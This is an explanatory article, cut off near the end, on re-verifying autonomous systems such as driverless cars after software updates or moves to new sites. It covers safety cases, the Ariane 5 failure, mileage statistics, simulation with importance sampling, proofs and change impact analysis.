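# Verifying autonomous systems again at new sites and after software changes

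## What verification is, and what counts as a change

An autonomous system is a machine or program that works out for itself how to reach a goal people give it. Examples include driverless taxis, survey drones and underwater vehicles. Before anyone relies on such a system, its developers check a particular version of it in particular surroundings. If they later update the software, or the operator expands to another city, some of the results may no longer be valid. Re-verification means determining which results are still valid and repeating checks where needed.

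### The vocabulary

Engineers use "verification" more narrowly than most people do. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation*, a chapter of the agency's systems engineering handbook, defines it as proving by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration that a product meets each of its written requirements (each sentence with a "shall" in it). Validation means showing that the product does its intended job in its intended environment. Suppose a driverless car has the requirement that it shall stop at least ten feet short of a pedestrian. A team can verify this by driving the car at a dummy on a test track several hundred times and measuring the gap. The car could pass every time and still be useless on a market street where somebody is always within ten feet, because it would never move. Validation should catch that problem.

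The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which the designers built the system, such as road types, speeds, weather and time of day. In a draft standard, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) gave examples: a car might have a top speed of 70 km/h in the dry and 40 km/h in rain, or its ODD might include light rain, under 2.5 mm an hour, but nothing heavier. The target operational domain (TOD) is the set of conditions the car will meet at a given place and time. In the published standard, ISO (2023) treats the ODD as a specification of the driving system and the TOD as a description of an environment in which various systems may have to work. The two need not match. If the car limited to light rain goes to a city with November downpours, the downpours are part of the TOD but outside the ODD, so the car needs a safe fallback, such as pulling over.

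ISO defines the TOD as a set of conditions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, argue that a set is not enough, because how often each condition occurs also matters. In their example, adverse situations, such as rain or heavy traffic in bad light, make up 14% of what a car meets in one city in autumn and winter and 9% in spring and summer. Suppose the car fails in one in a thousand adverse situations and never otherwise. It fails in 14 of every 100,000 situations in autumn and winter and 9 of every 100,000 in spring and summer, though neither the car nor the set of possible conditions has changed.

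Operational evidence is the record of a system in real use, including both failures and failure-free running. An example would be a taxi company's log of a million miles in Phoenix, including the three times a car hit something. Such a log usually becomes part of a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes how Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, approaches its safety case. The paper takes its definition of a safety case from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, under which the argument must show that "a system is safe for a given application in a given environment". Because the environment is part of the claim, moving the car to a new environment changes the claim. Waymo's case also covers the whole taxi service,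 including dispatch, roadside crews and the remote staff who advise a car in difficulty.

Safety cases may soon carry legal weight in many countries. A new UN regulation on driverless vehicles centres on a safety case (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). According to the notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, the regulation takes effect unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months.

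No safety case can show that a system has zero risk. Residual risk is the risk that remains once every safety measure is in place. For example, a child may run out from behind a parked van, closer than the car's braking distance, and no sensor will enable the car to stop in time. The safety case must include an argument that the residual risk is small enough to accept.

### Why autonomous systems are harder to verify

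An assembly-line robot may work all day without help, but engineers can predict what it will do because its owners control everything around it. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, call such a machine automated. They keep "autonomous" for systems that make their own decisions in complex and unpredictable surroundings. A tester can often list a conventional system's inputs and the correct output for each. A driverless car chooses its actions from what it senses, which depends on the street, on what other people do, and partly on what the car itself did a second earlier. No tester could list all of those inputs, which is one reason testing before release cannot cover every condition.

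Writing down the correct output is also hard. People expect a driver to do something reasonable when a lorry blocks the lane, but as Leahy and colleagues point out, "reasonable" is very difficult to turn into requirements. Even the simple rule about stopping ten feet from a pedestrian has several parts: which sensor signals count as a pedestrian, the decision to stop, and the braking. Engineers describe each part in different terms, so they may verify each one separately without verifying the rule as a whole.

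Learned components make perception especially hard to verify. A neural network learns to recognise pedestrians from training examples, so it has no line of code defining a pedestrian that a reviewer could check against a requirement or compare with the previous version after retraining. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments for the British defence laboratory Dstl, count this poor traceability among the reasons to doubt that a change is safe. They mainly recommend more testing, to show that the retrained version performs as well as the old one, followed by a small-scale release. They acknowledge that even then the evidence may not remove the doubt.

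### Changes to the system and changes to its surroundings

A test result applies to one version of a system in the surroundings where it was tested. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues call this pair of version and surroundings the "context". If version 7 passes in Phoenix, the claim that version 8 will do as well there, or that version 7 will do as well in Denver, needs its own justification, even if a short one.

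The system changes when developers edit code, retrain a model, fit new sensors or revise maps, or when the operator gives its remote staff new procedures. One large change is the sixth-generation system that Waymo (2026) announced, which runs on a new vehicle. It has new radar and lidar (laser distance sensors), and its higher-resolution cameras number less than half as many as the fifth generation's. Waymo calls the system the product of nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles, but cars with older equipment drove those miles, since the new hardware was only then about to start driving without a human on hand. Using the miles as evidence about the new cars therefore requires an argument about what the two generations have in common.

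A car's surroundings change when it moves to another city, but they can also change where it already drives, as when winter comes, traffic gets heavier or the council changes its rules. Waymo (2025) wrote that the same driving system that navigates foggy San Francisco can navigate snowy Denver. The company had by then driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, and it treats icy streets, ploughed roads, slush and tyre tracks through a light dusting as separate conditions. The claim about Denver may well be true, but the San Francisco miles are poor evidence for it because fog does not test braking on ice. Local law matters too, since a right turn on a red light is legal at most junctions in Phoenix but illegal at most in New York City.

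The two kinds of change sometimes occur together. In December 2025 a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but occasionally request confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. A spike in requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for a reply added to the jams until Waymo paused the service. The confirmation procedure dated from the company's early deployment and had worked during smaller outages. The surroundings had changed suddenly, and the service had been outgrowing its procedure for some time. Waymo responded by changing the system, with a software update that gives the cars information about regional outages, and began revising its emergency procedures, and these changes also need to be checked.

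### Ariane 5 flight 501

The standard historical example of a proven component failing in new surroundings is the first Ariane 5, a European rocket. On 4 June 1996 it veered off its path about 37 seconds after engine ignition began, broke up and exploded. The software at fault had flown on Ariane 4 without such a failure. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) gives an unusually complete account, because searchers found both failed units near the launch pad and investigators could read their memories.

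The units were inertial reference systems, which use gyroscopes, accelerometers and a computer to calculate the rocket's attitude and velocity. Ariane 5 carried two with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby. Their design was practically the same as Ariane 4's.

Part of the software aligned the unit before launch, while the rocket stood still. Its results were meaningless after lift-off, but engineers on the earlier Ariane rockets let it run into the flight so that, if the countdown stopped in its last seconds, the crew could restart without a new alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. Crews had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need it because its launch preparation was different. The project kept it for commonality, and the Board presumed this was because people were reluctant to change software that worked well. On Ariane 5 it therefore ran for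 about 40 seconds after lift-off.

During those seconds the software kept calculating a quantity called horizontal bias, which depends on the horizontal velocity that the unit senses. It converted the value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. On Ariane 4 the value stayed within that range while the alignment ran. Ariane 5 accelerates harder at the start, and on its trajectory horizontal velocity builds up five times as fast. About 30 seconds after lift-off the value passed the limit and the conversion failed, and the software had no code to handle the error.

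The specification required the processor to shut down after any such error. The standby unit stopped first, and the active one stopped about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The active unit then put out a diagnostic pattern, which the rocket's main computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, the boosters tore loose, and the self-destruct system fired. The designers had included the standby unit to protect against random breakdowns, and it could not protect against an error in the design that both units shared.

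Engineers had analysed every conversion of this sort for overflow and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected, including horizontal bias, because the computer's maximum workload target was 80% and because they reasoned that these values were either physically limited or had a large margin. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data in that reasoning. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements.

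That omission also explains why no one tested the unit on the new flight path. Engineers verify against the written requirements, and these did not include that path. The unit had gone through rigorous equipment tests, in some respects harsher than Ariane 5 demanded, and its supplier had followed the specification, including the shutdown it required. Testers could have mounted the unit on a turntable and fed it simulated accelerometer signals for the predicted flight, and the Board concluded that this would have exposed the fault.

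There was another chance at the level of the whole rocket. Engineers ran a large number of simulated flights with much of the real equipment connected, but with software models in place of the two inertial units. The original plan had been to connect the real ones. In 1992 the project reversed it, on the grounds that:

- the units had already passed qualification on their own;
- the test electronics could not match the precision of the real measurements;
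- engineers could simulate failure modes only with a model;
- the unit worked in cycles of 1 millisecond and the simulation in cycles of 6.

The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but disagreed with the decision to leave the real unit out of the test loop. A system test checks whether the whole system works in its particular application, and the Board saw "a definite risk" in treating the unit as validated by its own qualification or by its use on Ariane 4. It would have given up some precision to include the real unit. When investigators later ran the unit's software against the actual trajectory, the same failure occurred.

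The Board recommended putting trajectory data into specifications and test requirements, and checking all flight software for unstated assumptions about the values it would receive. The European Space Agency said in *Ariane 501* (1996) that it would act on every recommendation, including switching off the alignment after lift-off and simulating real trajectories on the unit's electronics.

Ariane 5 was a new rocket, but it reused an inertial unit that had hardly changed, so for that unit the main change was in its surroundings. Whether a change counts as a new system or as new surroundings therefore depends on where one draws the system's boundary, and it seems wise to draw one around each reused component as well as around the whole vehicle. Ariane 5 was also an easier case than a driverless car, because engineers could predict the new flight path and feed it into a test bench, whereas nobody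 has equivalent data for the streets of Denver in January.

### The order of work

After a change, the developer or operator first decides whether it calls for new verification, though the law may also govern that decision. If it does, assessors weigh the old evidence. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues find that in current practice assessors often either carry the old record over whole or discard it. The test programme for the new site or version then covers whatever the old evidence cannot support. Once the results are in, the people responsible update the safety case and approve or refuse the release. An approved release goes into service on a small scale, and the operator widens it as results come in while watching for failures and further changes. Bloomfield and colleagues note that holding an update back can be riskier than releasing it, for instance when the old version has a critical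 flaw or its surroundings have already changed.

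## Why testing before release cannot cover every condition

Autonomous systems need to be verified again after release largely because developers cannot test them beforehand in every condition they will meet. Conditions combine in too many ways, the worst failures are too rare to observe in a test programme, nobody can list every situation in advance, and the world keeps changing after the tests end. These four arguments are separate, and some are stronger than others.

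### Too many combinations

Suppose ten conditions affect how a driverless car behaves at a junction, such as the weather, the light, the road surface and the number of pedestrians, and each has only five possible values. The weather, for example, could be dry, drizzle, heavy rain, fog or snow. That gives 5^10, or 9,765,625, combinations. At one minute per test, day and night, a single car would need more than 18 years to test them all. If a pedestrian can also step off the kerb at any of 20 moments as the car approaches, there are about 195 million cases, and testing them would take some 370 years.

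This arithmetic rules out testing every combination, but not every combination needs a test. Some never occur, and many others differ in ways that don't affect the car. A tester could also cover only every pair of values. Ten conditions with five possible values each form 45 pairs of conditions and 1,125 pairs of values. Each test covers 45 pairs of values, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all, although they may miss a fault that occurs only when three conditions combine.

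Random sampling also avoids the need to test every situation. A pollster needs about as many interviews in a country of 300 million people as in one of 5 million, because accuracy depends on sample size and hardly at all on population size. Similarly, if a car fails in one situation out of a hundred, a few thousand random tests will give a decent estimate of that rate, whether there are ten million possible situations or ten billion.

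The large number of cases matters more when a system can work in one case and fail in a very similar one. An engineer who has seen a bridge hold 40 tonnes need not test it with 39. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that software offers no such assurance. It tends to fail on particular, non-obvious combinations of events rather than when a measurable stress gets too high.

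Test designers still have to assume that results carry over between similar conditions. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a set of driving tests modelled on the human licence exam. They assume that a car that passes one case would very probably pass similar ones, and the harder the case, the smaller the range of similar cases they let it represent. In *Part II* (2026), they tried this out using 36 combinations of gap and speed difference to represent all the ways another car might cut in.

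The same experiments revealed a fault that fits the assumption poorly. In a small roundabout, the open-source driving program Autoware.Universe sometimes replanned its path when another car edged in, and then got stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in a particular position relative to each other. The fault appeared in a simulation of continuous traffic, and Liu and colleagues think it would have been hard to find with tests of separate scenarios. Autoware's developers then fixed it.

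### Failures too rare to count

Random sampling needs relatively few trials to detect a failure that happens once in a hundred, but road deaths are much rarer. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more often than human drivers do. Their study, *Driving to Safety*, written for the US research institute RAND Corporation, used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark.

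Let p be the chance of a death in any one mile, and assume that it is the same for every mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants n to be large enough that a car with this death rate would have only a 5% chance of a clean record. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ ln(1/0.05) / p ≈ 3 / p

The first approximation holds because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is tiny, and the second because ln(20) is 2.996. If p is 1.09 in 100 million, n is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving round the clock at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

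That figure applies only if nobody dies. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below a limit, would require data on about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

A tester can reduce the required mileage by accepting less confidence. At 50% confidence, 64 million miles without a death would be enough, but a car exactly as deadly as the average human driver would pass that test half the time. Kalra and Paddock say carmakers sometimes use this confidence level for components. A stricter safety target increases the required mileage. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, mention engineering goals of being a hundred or a thousand times safer than human drivers.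 Demonstrating a hundredfold improvement with 95% confidence takes more than 27 billion miles without a death.

Waymo reports more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, so it took years of public service to reach roughly the distance that the RAND calculation requires before release. The record would meet the 95% standard only if nobody had died in any of the crashes. The miles would also have to come from one system that never changed, driving in constant conditions, because the formula assumes a constant p. As Zhao and colleagues note, real fleets get new software and move to new places while the miles accumulate. Waymo drove 92 million of its miles in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles and the rest in Austin and Atlanta, using many versions of the software.

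Even with a fleet as large as Waymo's, three months of driving with one software version would reveal little about its rate of fatal crashes. According to Quartz (2026), the fleet's total through March was over 220 million miles, so the cars drove roughly 50 million in the next three months. If Waymo had not changed the software during that time and nobody had died, the record would still be weak evidence of safety, because a fleet no safer than the average human driver would have had a 58% chance of driving that far without a death.

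More common events can be tested over fewer miles. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3/p is only about 4 million miles. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. This implies about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 expected for human drivers. With 185 events, the margin of error on Waymo's own rate is about 14% either way, so chance cannot explain the gap.

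The company reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, a reduction of 55, which implies about three crashes instead of 58. Three is a small count, but a fleet with a true average of nine would rarely have so few, and even nine would be far below 58. An independent study of about 50 million miles, which TechSpot reported in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

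This is strong evidence that the fleet as a whole has been safer than human drivers where it has driven. Waymo uses human benchmarks for surface streets, and according to Quartz, analysts caution that the miles come from urban roads the company had mapped beforehand. A version with a high injury rate can also go unnoticed in the average. If one version had twice the usual injury rate but drove only 5% of the miles, it would raise the overall rate by 5%, well inside the margin of error.

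The safety evidence came after release. By the end of 2015, Google's test fleet, the forerunner of Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and been in 11 crashes. Researchers who compared the fleet with human drivers could draw no conclusion about injuries or deaths.

### The earlier results on very high reliability

Software engineers faced this problem long before driverless cars carried paying passengers. The best-known target comes from aviation: less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails. Seeing one failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with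 one copy under test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies, and one failure is too few to estimate the failure rate reliably.

Testing would still take too long if developers repeatedly ran a program until it failed, fixed the bug, and extrapolated from the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which fixing the first few bugs cut one program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to fewer than one in a thousand. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target once developers had removed 23 bugs. But each remaining bug causes failures more rarely than the last, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the corresponding figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

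Littlewood and Strigini modeled how confident an observer can be in a program after watching it run without a failure. In their model, if the observer knows nothing about the program beforehand and sees it run for t₀ hours without a failure, the chance that it runs for another t hours without one is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has an even chance of lasting 1,000 more and about one chance in a thousand of lasting a million more. Even odds on a billion hours would require watching it run that long without a failure first.

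Knowledge from other sources, such as a good record with similar designs, helps. But in one example, an observer who tests a system for 1,000 hours and wants even odds that it will run for a million hours without failure must more or less believe in those odds before testing. Conservative Bayesian inference, a later method for using such beliefs cautiously, addresses how much old evidence still counts.

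Neither paper rules out very reliable software, but testing cannot establish such reliability before release. Littlewood and Strigini cite American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year. The evidence came from the record of a great many copies in use.

Cars are also easier to verify by testing than airliners. At 25 miles per hour, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 2.7 deaths per 10 million hours, a target some 270 times looser than aviation's. A large fleet can therefore approach the necessary mileage within years, but a developer with a hundred test cars cannot do so before its launch date.

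### Situations nobody has listed

A test track or a list of scenarios contains only the conditions someone thought to include. Leahy and colleagues observe that modelling an unknown aspect of the environment is impossible by definition, so designers rely on what they expect. The San Francisco power cut was partly an example of this, since Waymo had planned for dark traffic signals but not for thousands of them at once.

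Driving on public roads partly overcomes this limit, because a car can meet situations there that nobody predicted. ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise even when nothing in the car has broken, relies on this. It requires developers to show that the risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and recommends exploring real roads and running long fleet tests (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*).

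Testing reveals unknown situations slowly. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of rare event, such as a mattress sliding off a lorry or a loose horse on the road, and each kind occurs on average once every 100 million miles. A test fleet would then meet one of these events about every 100,000 miles. After 10 million miles, it would have met about 95 of the 1,000 kinds and would still meet a new kind about every 110,000 miles, almost as often as when testing began. This may not matter much if the car handles most strange events well by slowing down, but the tester can only infer that it would do so for the other 905 kinds from how it handled the first 95.

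The argument about unlisted conditions therefore applies most strongly to tests drawn from a closed list. Road testing can encounter conditions that nobody listed, so the problem there is again that some are too rare to appear during the test. Nobody knows how many kinds of event remain unseen, which makes the problem harder.

### Changes after the test

A developer who tested a driverless car in every condition found in Phoenix in June could still miss conditions that arise by December, such as new bus lanes, more cyclists or a different mix of delivery robots on the pavements. Leahy and colleagues add that an autonomous system may itself change its surroundings. For example, pedestrians who learn that driverless cars always stop may start stepping out in front of them.

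Testing before release, however thorough, cannot cover conditions that do not exist yet. How much this matters depends on how quickly conditions change and in what way. A new coffee shop makes no difference to a car, and most road layouts last for years, so old test results usually lose their value gradually. Some changes are faster, and in the earlier example the change of season alone raised the failure rate by more than half.

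To convert a reliability figure from one environment to another, engineers would need to measure how demanding each environment is. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody knew how to describe the "stress" of a program's environment well enough to do this. ISO 21448 instead requires monitoring in service, which includes checking whether the developer's estimate of residual risk at release was accurate.

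### Speeding up the tests

People usually answer the argument about rarity by saying that developers can simulate dangerous events on a computer instead of waiting for them on real roads. Developers can save time in two ways, which have different limits.

One way to shorten testing is to run the same tests faster by cutting out the time a program sits idle between inputs. Butler and Finelli considered a program that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to process it. Such a program can go through a million years of inputs in days, and they estimated that testing it to their reliability target would take 16 days. With one input an hour, it would take about 32 years. A flight controller receives ten or more inputs a second and keeps its computer busy all the time, so there is no idle time to cut. Somebody must also decide whether each answer was right.

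Driverless cars resemble the flight controller in this respect, but developers can now run simulations on many computers at once. According to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven about 20 million by 2020. If simulated miles were as good as real ones, Waymo would by then have met even the more demanding requirement in the RAND calculation, 8.8 billion miles.

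The other way is to change which situations the car meets. In importance sampling, the tester makes dangerous situations much more frequent than in real traffic, then corrects the result for the increased frequency. Suppose another car cuts in sharply on one drive in 10,000, and the car under test crashes in a tenth of those cases and never otherwise. Its true crash rate is then one per 100,000 drives, so an ordinary simulation would need about 5 million drives to produce 50 crashes.

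The tester now alters the simulated traffic so that a sharp cut-in happens on every second drive. In 1,000 drives there are about 500 cut-ins and 50 crashes. Cut-ins are 5,000 times as common as in reality, so each crash counts as only 1/5,000 of a crash. Fifty crashes then count as 0.01, and 0.01 divided by 1,000 drives is one per 100,000, the correct answer, with one five-thousandth of the driving. The general formula is

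P(crash) ≈ (1/n) × Σ W(xᵢ) × C(xᵢ), where W(x) = P(x) / q(x)

Here xᵢ is the i-th of n simulated drives, and C(xᵢ) is 1 if it ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. P(x) is the probability of a drive x in natural traffic, q(x) is its probability in the altered traffic, and the weight W(x) is the correction. For a drive made up of many moments, the weight is the product of the ratios at each moment.

Liu and colleagues apply this to streets full of cars. They first build a model of natural traffic in which each simulated driver sometimes briefly fails to notice a neighbouring car. They adjust how often each kind of human error occurs until the mix of crashes resembles that in real traffic. For each manoeuvre a nearby car might make, the program multiplies how likely a human driver is to make it by how likely it is to cause a crash, and adds up the results for each car. It does this at every moment,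 picks the car with the highest total, and makes that car's dangerous manoeuvres more probable while the others go on driving normally.

The team then ran Autoware for about 3,500 laps of a simulated test site in Michigan. It crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The match is close, but the team had tuned the model to crash data, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

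Citing earlier work, Liu and colleagues say the method gives a speed-up of "orders of magnitude". Their trial of Autoware shows that the method can find faults, but it is a weak test of the speed-up, because ordinary simulation would also expose a program that crashes every 330 miles. The method would be more useful for a car that causes one death in several hundred million miles, but no real driving record is long enough to check the result for such a car.

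### What simulation leaves open

The correction in importance sampling is only as accurate as P(x), the tester's knowledge of natural traffic. In the example above, if sharp cut-ins in a new city happened on one drive in 1,000 and the tester still used the old figure, the estimate would be ten times too low, even though the arithmetic was correct and the margin of error looked small.

A situation missing from the traffic model has zero probability, natural or altered, so reweighting cannot produce it. Simulated traffic can combine familiar things in unexpected ways, as it did in the roundabout, but it will not include a loose horse unless someone has programmed one. Importance sampling therefore addresses the problem of rare situations but not that of unlisted ones.

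Liu and colleagues choose which situations to exaggerate by estimating the danger of each manoeuvre with a model of human driving, which stands in for the car under test. If a driverless car had trouble with a situation that people find easy, the simulator would seldom produce it, and a moderate number of runs could miss most of the car's crashes. The method is unbiased, meaning it gives the right answer on average over many repetitions, but a single set of runs can still be badly off. The team mixes in natural behaviour to reduce this risk.

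Simulated sensors are another weak point. In the Autoware trial, the testers bypassed perception and gave the program the exact position of every object. They did the same on a real track, where a Lincoln drove among virtual cars and had crashes like the simulated ones. Both tests therefore evaluated Autoware's decisions but not its perception, and a car that decides perfectly can still fail to detect a pedestrian in the glare of a low sun. Liu and colleagues call the gap between simulation and reality one of the biggest challenges in this kind of evaluation. They suggest newer sensor simulators and "world models" (learned simulations of how scenes develop) as possible remedies.

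Betschinske and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt, funded by the car supplier Continental, reviewed the known ways to reduce the mileage of road tests. For each method, they checked whether the saving can be quantified, what threatens the method's validity, what steps are missing from the argument, and whether it works without access to the system's internal workings. Several methods looked promising, but all had missing steps or other substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace road tests.

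A draft ISO document on automated driving suggests that cars able to drive themselves under some conditions need about as much real-world testing as existing driver-assistance systems. The usual statistical derivation would give a far larger, impractical amount. The draft's figure may be reasonable if other evidence makes up the difference, but the judgement that a car is safe would then depend heavily on that evidence.

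Simulations are especially valuable for testing new software versions because developers can reuse them. The limits described here apply each time developers reuse them.

### Proof instead of testing

Mathematical proof looks like a complete answer to the argument about combinations, because one proof can cover infinitely many cases. Take a car that needs half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared or harder. Its stopping distance from speed v is at most

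0.5v + v² / (2 × 6)

At 13 metres per second, about 29 miles per hour, the stopping distance is 20.6 metres. Stopping distance increases with speed, so the car stops within 20.6 metres from any speed up to 13 metres per second. This one-line proof covers every speed in that range, which testing could not cover.

On ice, however, the same car might brake at only 1.5 metres per second squared, and then it needs almost 63 metres to stop. The proof is still correct, but it assumed braking at 6 metres per second squared, which the car may not achieve in Denver in January. A proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, and no technique for checking proofs can establish that the description is accurate. Littlewood and Strigini regard this as a more fundamental problem than mistakes in the proofs themselves, which they expected better techniques to reduce greatly. Engineers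 in other fields add a safety margin to allow for a mismatch between the description and reality, but for software it is often unclear what that margin would be.

An engineer could have proved that the horizontal bias value always fits into 16 bits during an Ariane 4 flight. The proof would have been sound for Ariane 4, but it would have made reusing the software on Ariane 5 look safer than it was.

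Learned perception is even harder to verify. Zhao and colleagues note that developers cannot yet prove the design of learned software correct, despite a great deal of research. They see more promise in the small safety subsystems that monitor it, such as one that only brings the car to a safe stop. Such a subsystem is simple enough to verify by conventional methods, and well-founded confidence in it reduces the number of miles of road testing needed.

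A developer can also have the car check a proof's assumptions while it drives. A monitor can compare the car's actual deceleration with the 6 metres per second squared assumed in the proof and raise an alarm when the deceleration is lower. Leahy and colleagues use almost the same example and point out that the monitor alone cannot determine what the car should do next. The car might brake earlier from then on, drive only in safer conditions or stop altogether, and somebody has to verify that response too.

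## Deciding whether a new site or an update calls for new verification

A developer that releases new software every few weeks cannot repeat its whole test programme each time, and after most updates it would learn little from doing so. Engineers choose what to repeat through change impact analysis, in which they trace the requirements, tests and safety arguments that a change could affect. Some legal rules require a new approval after certain changes, whatever the engineers conclude, while others leave the decision to the company.

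### Tracing a change

Suppose a company's driverless cars too often fail to detect people in dark clothes at night. Its engineers add 200,000 night-time pictures to the training data and retrain the neural network that detects pedestrians.

The team first lists everything that changed. The detector's weights (the numbers inside the network that training adjusts) are new. The network is also slightly larger, so it takes 55 milliseconds per picture instead of 40. The cameras, the brakes and the rest of the software are the same. An automatic comparison of the two versions gives a more reliable list than the team's memory, because it also picks up accidental changes, such as a newer copy of a shared software library.

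Next they trace each change to the requirements, hazards and tests it affects. Developers of safety-critical systems keep a table that links every requirement to the hazard it guards against, the components that fulfil it and the tests that check it. For the detector, the obvious links are to the required distances for noticing a pedestrian by day and by night, and to the hazard of running someone over. The engineers then follow the detector's output to the components that use it, such as the tracker, which joins detections in successive pictures into a path for each person. If the tracker drops anyone the detector misses three times in a row, the new detector could miss fewer people overall but cause more drops, because its misses come in longer runs.

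The effects of the extra 15 milliseconds need tracing too. At 13 metres per second the car travels only about 20 centimetres in that time, but the earlier proof that it stops within 20.6 metres holds only if it reacts within half a second. If the old version took 490 milliseconds, the new one takes 505, and the proof no longer applies. Someone who thought of the update as better night vision would probably not have checked the reaction time.

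Finally the engineers decide how much to retest:

| Item | Link to the change | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian detector | Retrained | Full retest, by day as well as by night |
| Tracker and route planner | Use the detector's output | Partial retest: scenarios with people on foot |
| Emergency stop | Starts 15 ms later | Partial retest: timing, and the stops with least room to spare |
| Door locks | None | No retest |

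To skip retesting, engineers need evidence that the change doesn't affect any safety requirement. A partial retest is enough if they can identify which parts of the system the change affects. If they can't, or if the change undermines an assumption that most of the safety case depends on, they have to retest the whole system.

The steps are the same for a new site, but the list contains differences between the two places. A move from Phoenix to Denver adds ice, which affects every requirement that involves stopping. A move between neighboring Phoenix suburbs may add little except new maps.

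The method misses any effect that the table of links omits. On Ariane 5, the new flight path affected the horizontal bias value, but the project had left the flight path out of the inertial unit's requirements. Engineers who traced the change through those requirements would have found nothing to retest.

### Why learned components are harder to trace

In modular code, a programmer can often show which parts of the program a change can affect. For example, a function that sets the following distance might have one branch for rain and another for dry roads. If the programmer edits only the rain branch, standard tools can confirm that the dry branch is unchanged and list every other function that uses the result. The edit could still have side effects through timing or shared memory, but engineers know to look for them.

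A neural network has no separate branch of code for each condition, such as rain. Retraining usually changes most of its weights, and its output for any one picture depends on a great many of them. Adding night-time pictures to the training data can therefore change what the detector does at noon, so it needs a full retest by day too, as listed in the table above.

The same difficulty affects components that a developer buys or reuses. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that a developer cannot check a general-purpose vision network once and then fine-tune it (train it further) for each task, because fine-tuning changes the weights and makes all earlier proofs and validation obsolete. This is clearly right for proofs but seems too strong for test results, since a lightly adjusted network will usually behave much like its predecessor.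 A developer who relies on the old results still needs a separate argument for how much evidence they provide about the adjusted network.

Ullrich and colleagues suggest using data instead. A monitor in the car can compare camera images with the training data and flag any that are unlike anything in it. If such images become common, an assumption behind the tests has failed, and the developer has to either narrow the conditions in which the car drives or improve the system. Such monitoring is particularly useful for detecting unannounced changes in the surroundings, such as a new kind of scooter.

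Tracing is almost no use for "end-to-end" systems, in which one AI model does the whole driving task from perception to decision. The table of links has a single component, connected to every requirement, so by the rule above any retraining calls for a full retest. Japan raised related concerns in an October 2026 paper for the UN's talks on vehicle rules. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks those talks, Japan's concerns were that people can see little of how such a model decides, and have trouble reproducing its behaviour or finding the cause of an accident. Japan also collected views from governments and industry on topics including retraining. The common view, according to GlobalAutoRegs, was that the new UN regulation on automated driving generally suits end-to-end systems and that they should not be a special case.

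### Vehicle rules at the UN and in the EU

In Europe and many other places, an authority must approve a vehicle design before the manufacturer may sell cars built to it. This is called type approval, and it raises the question of when an updated car is still the approved type.

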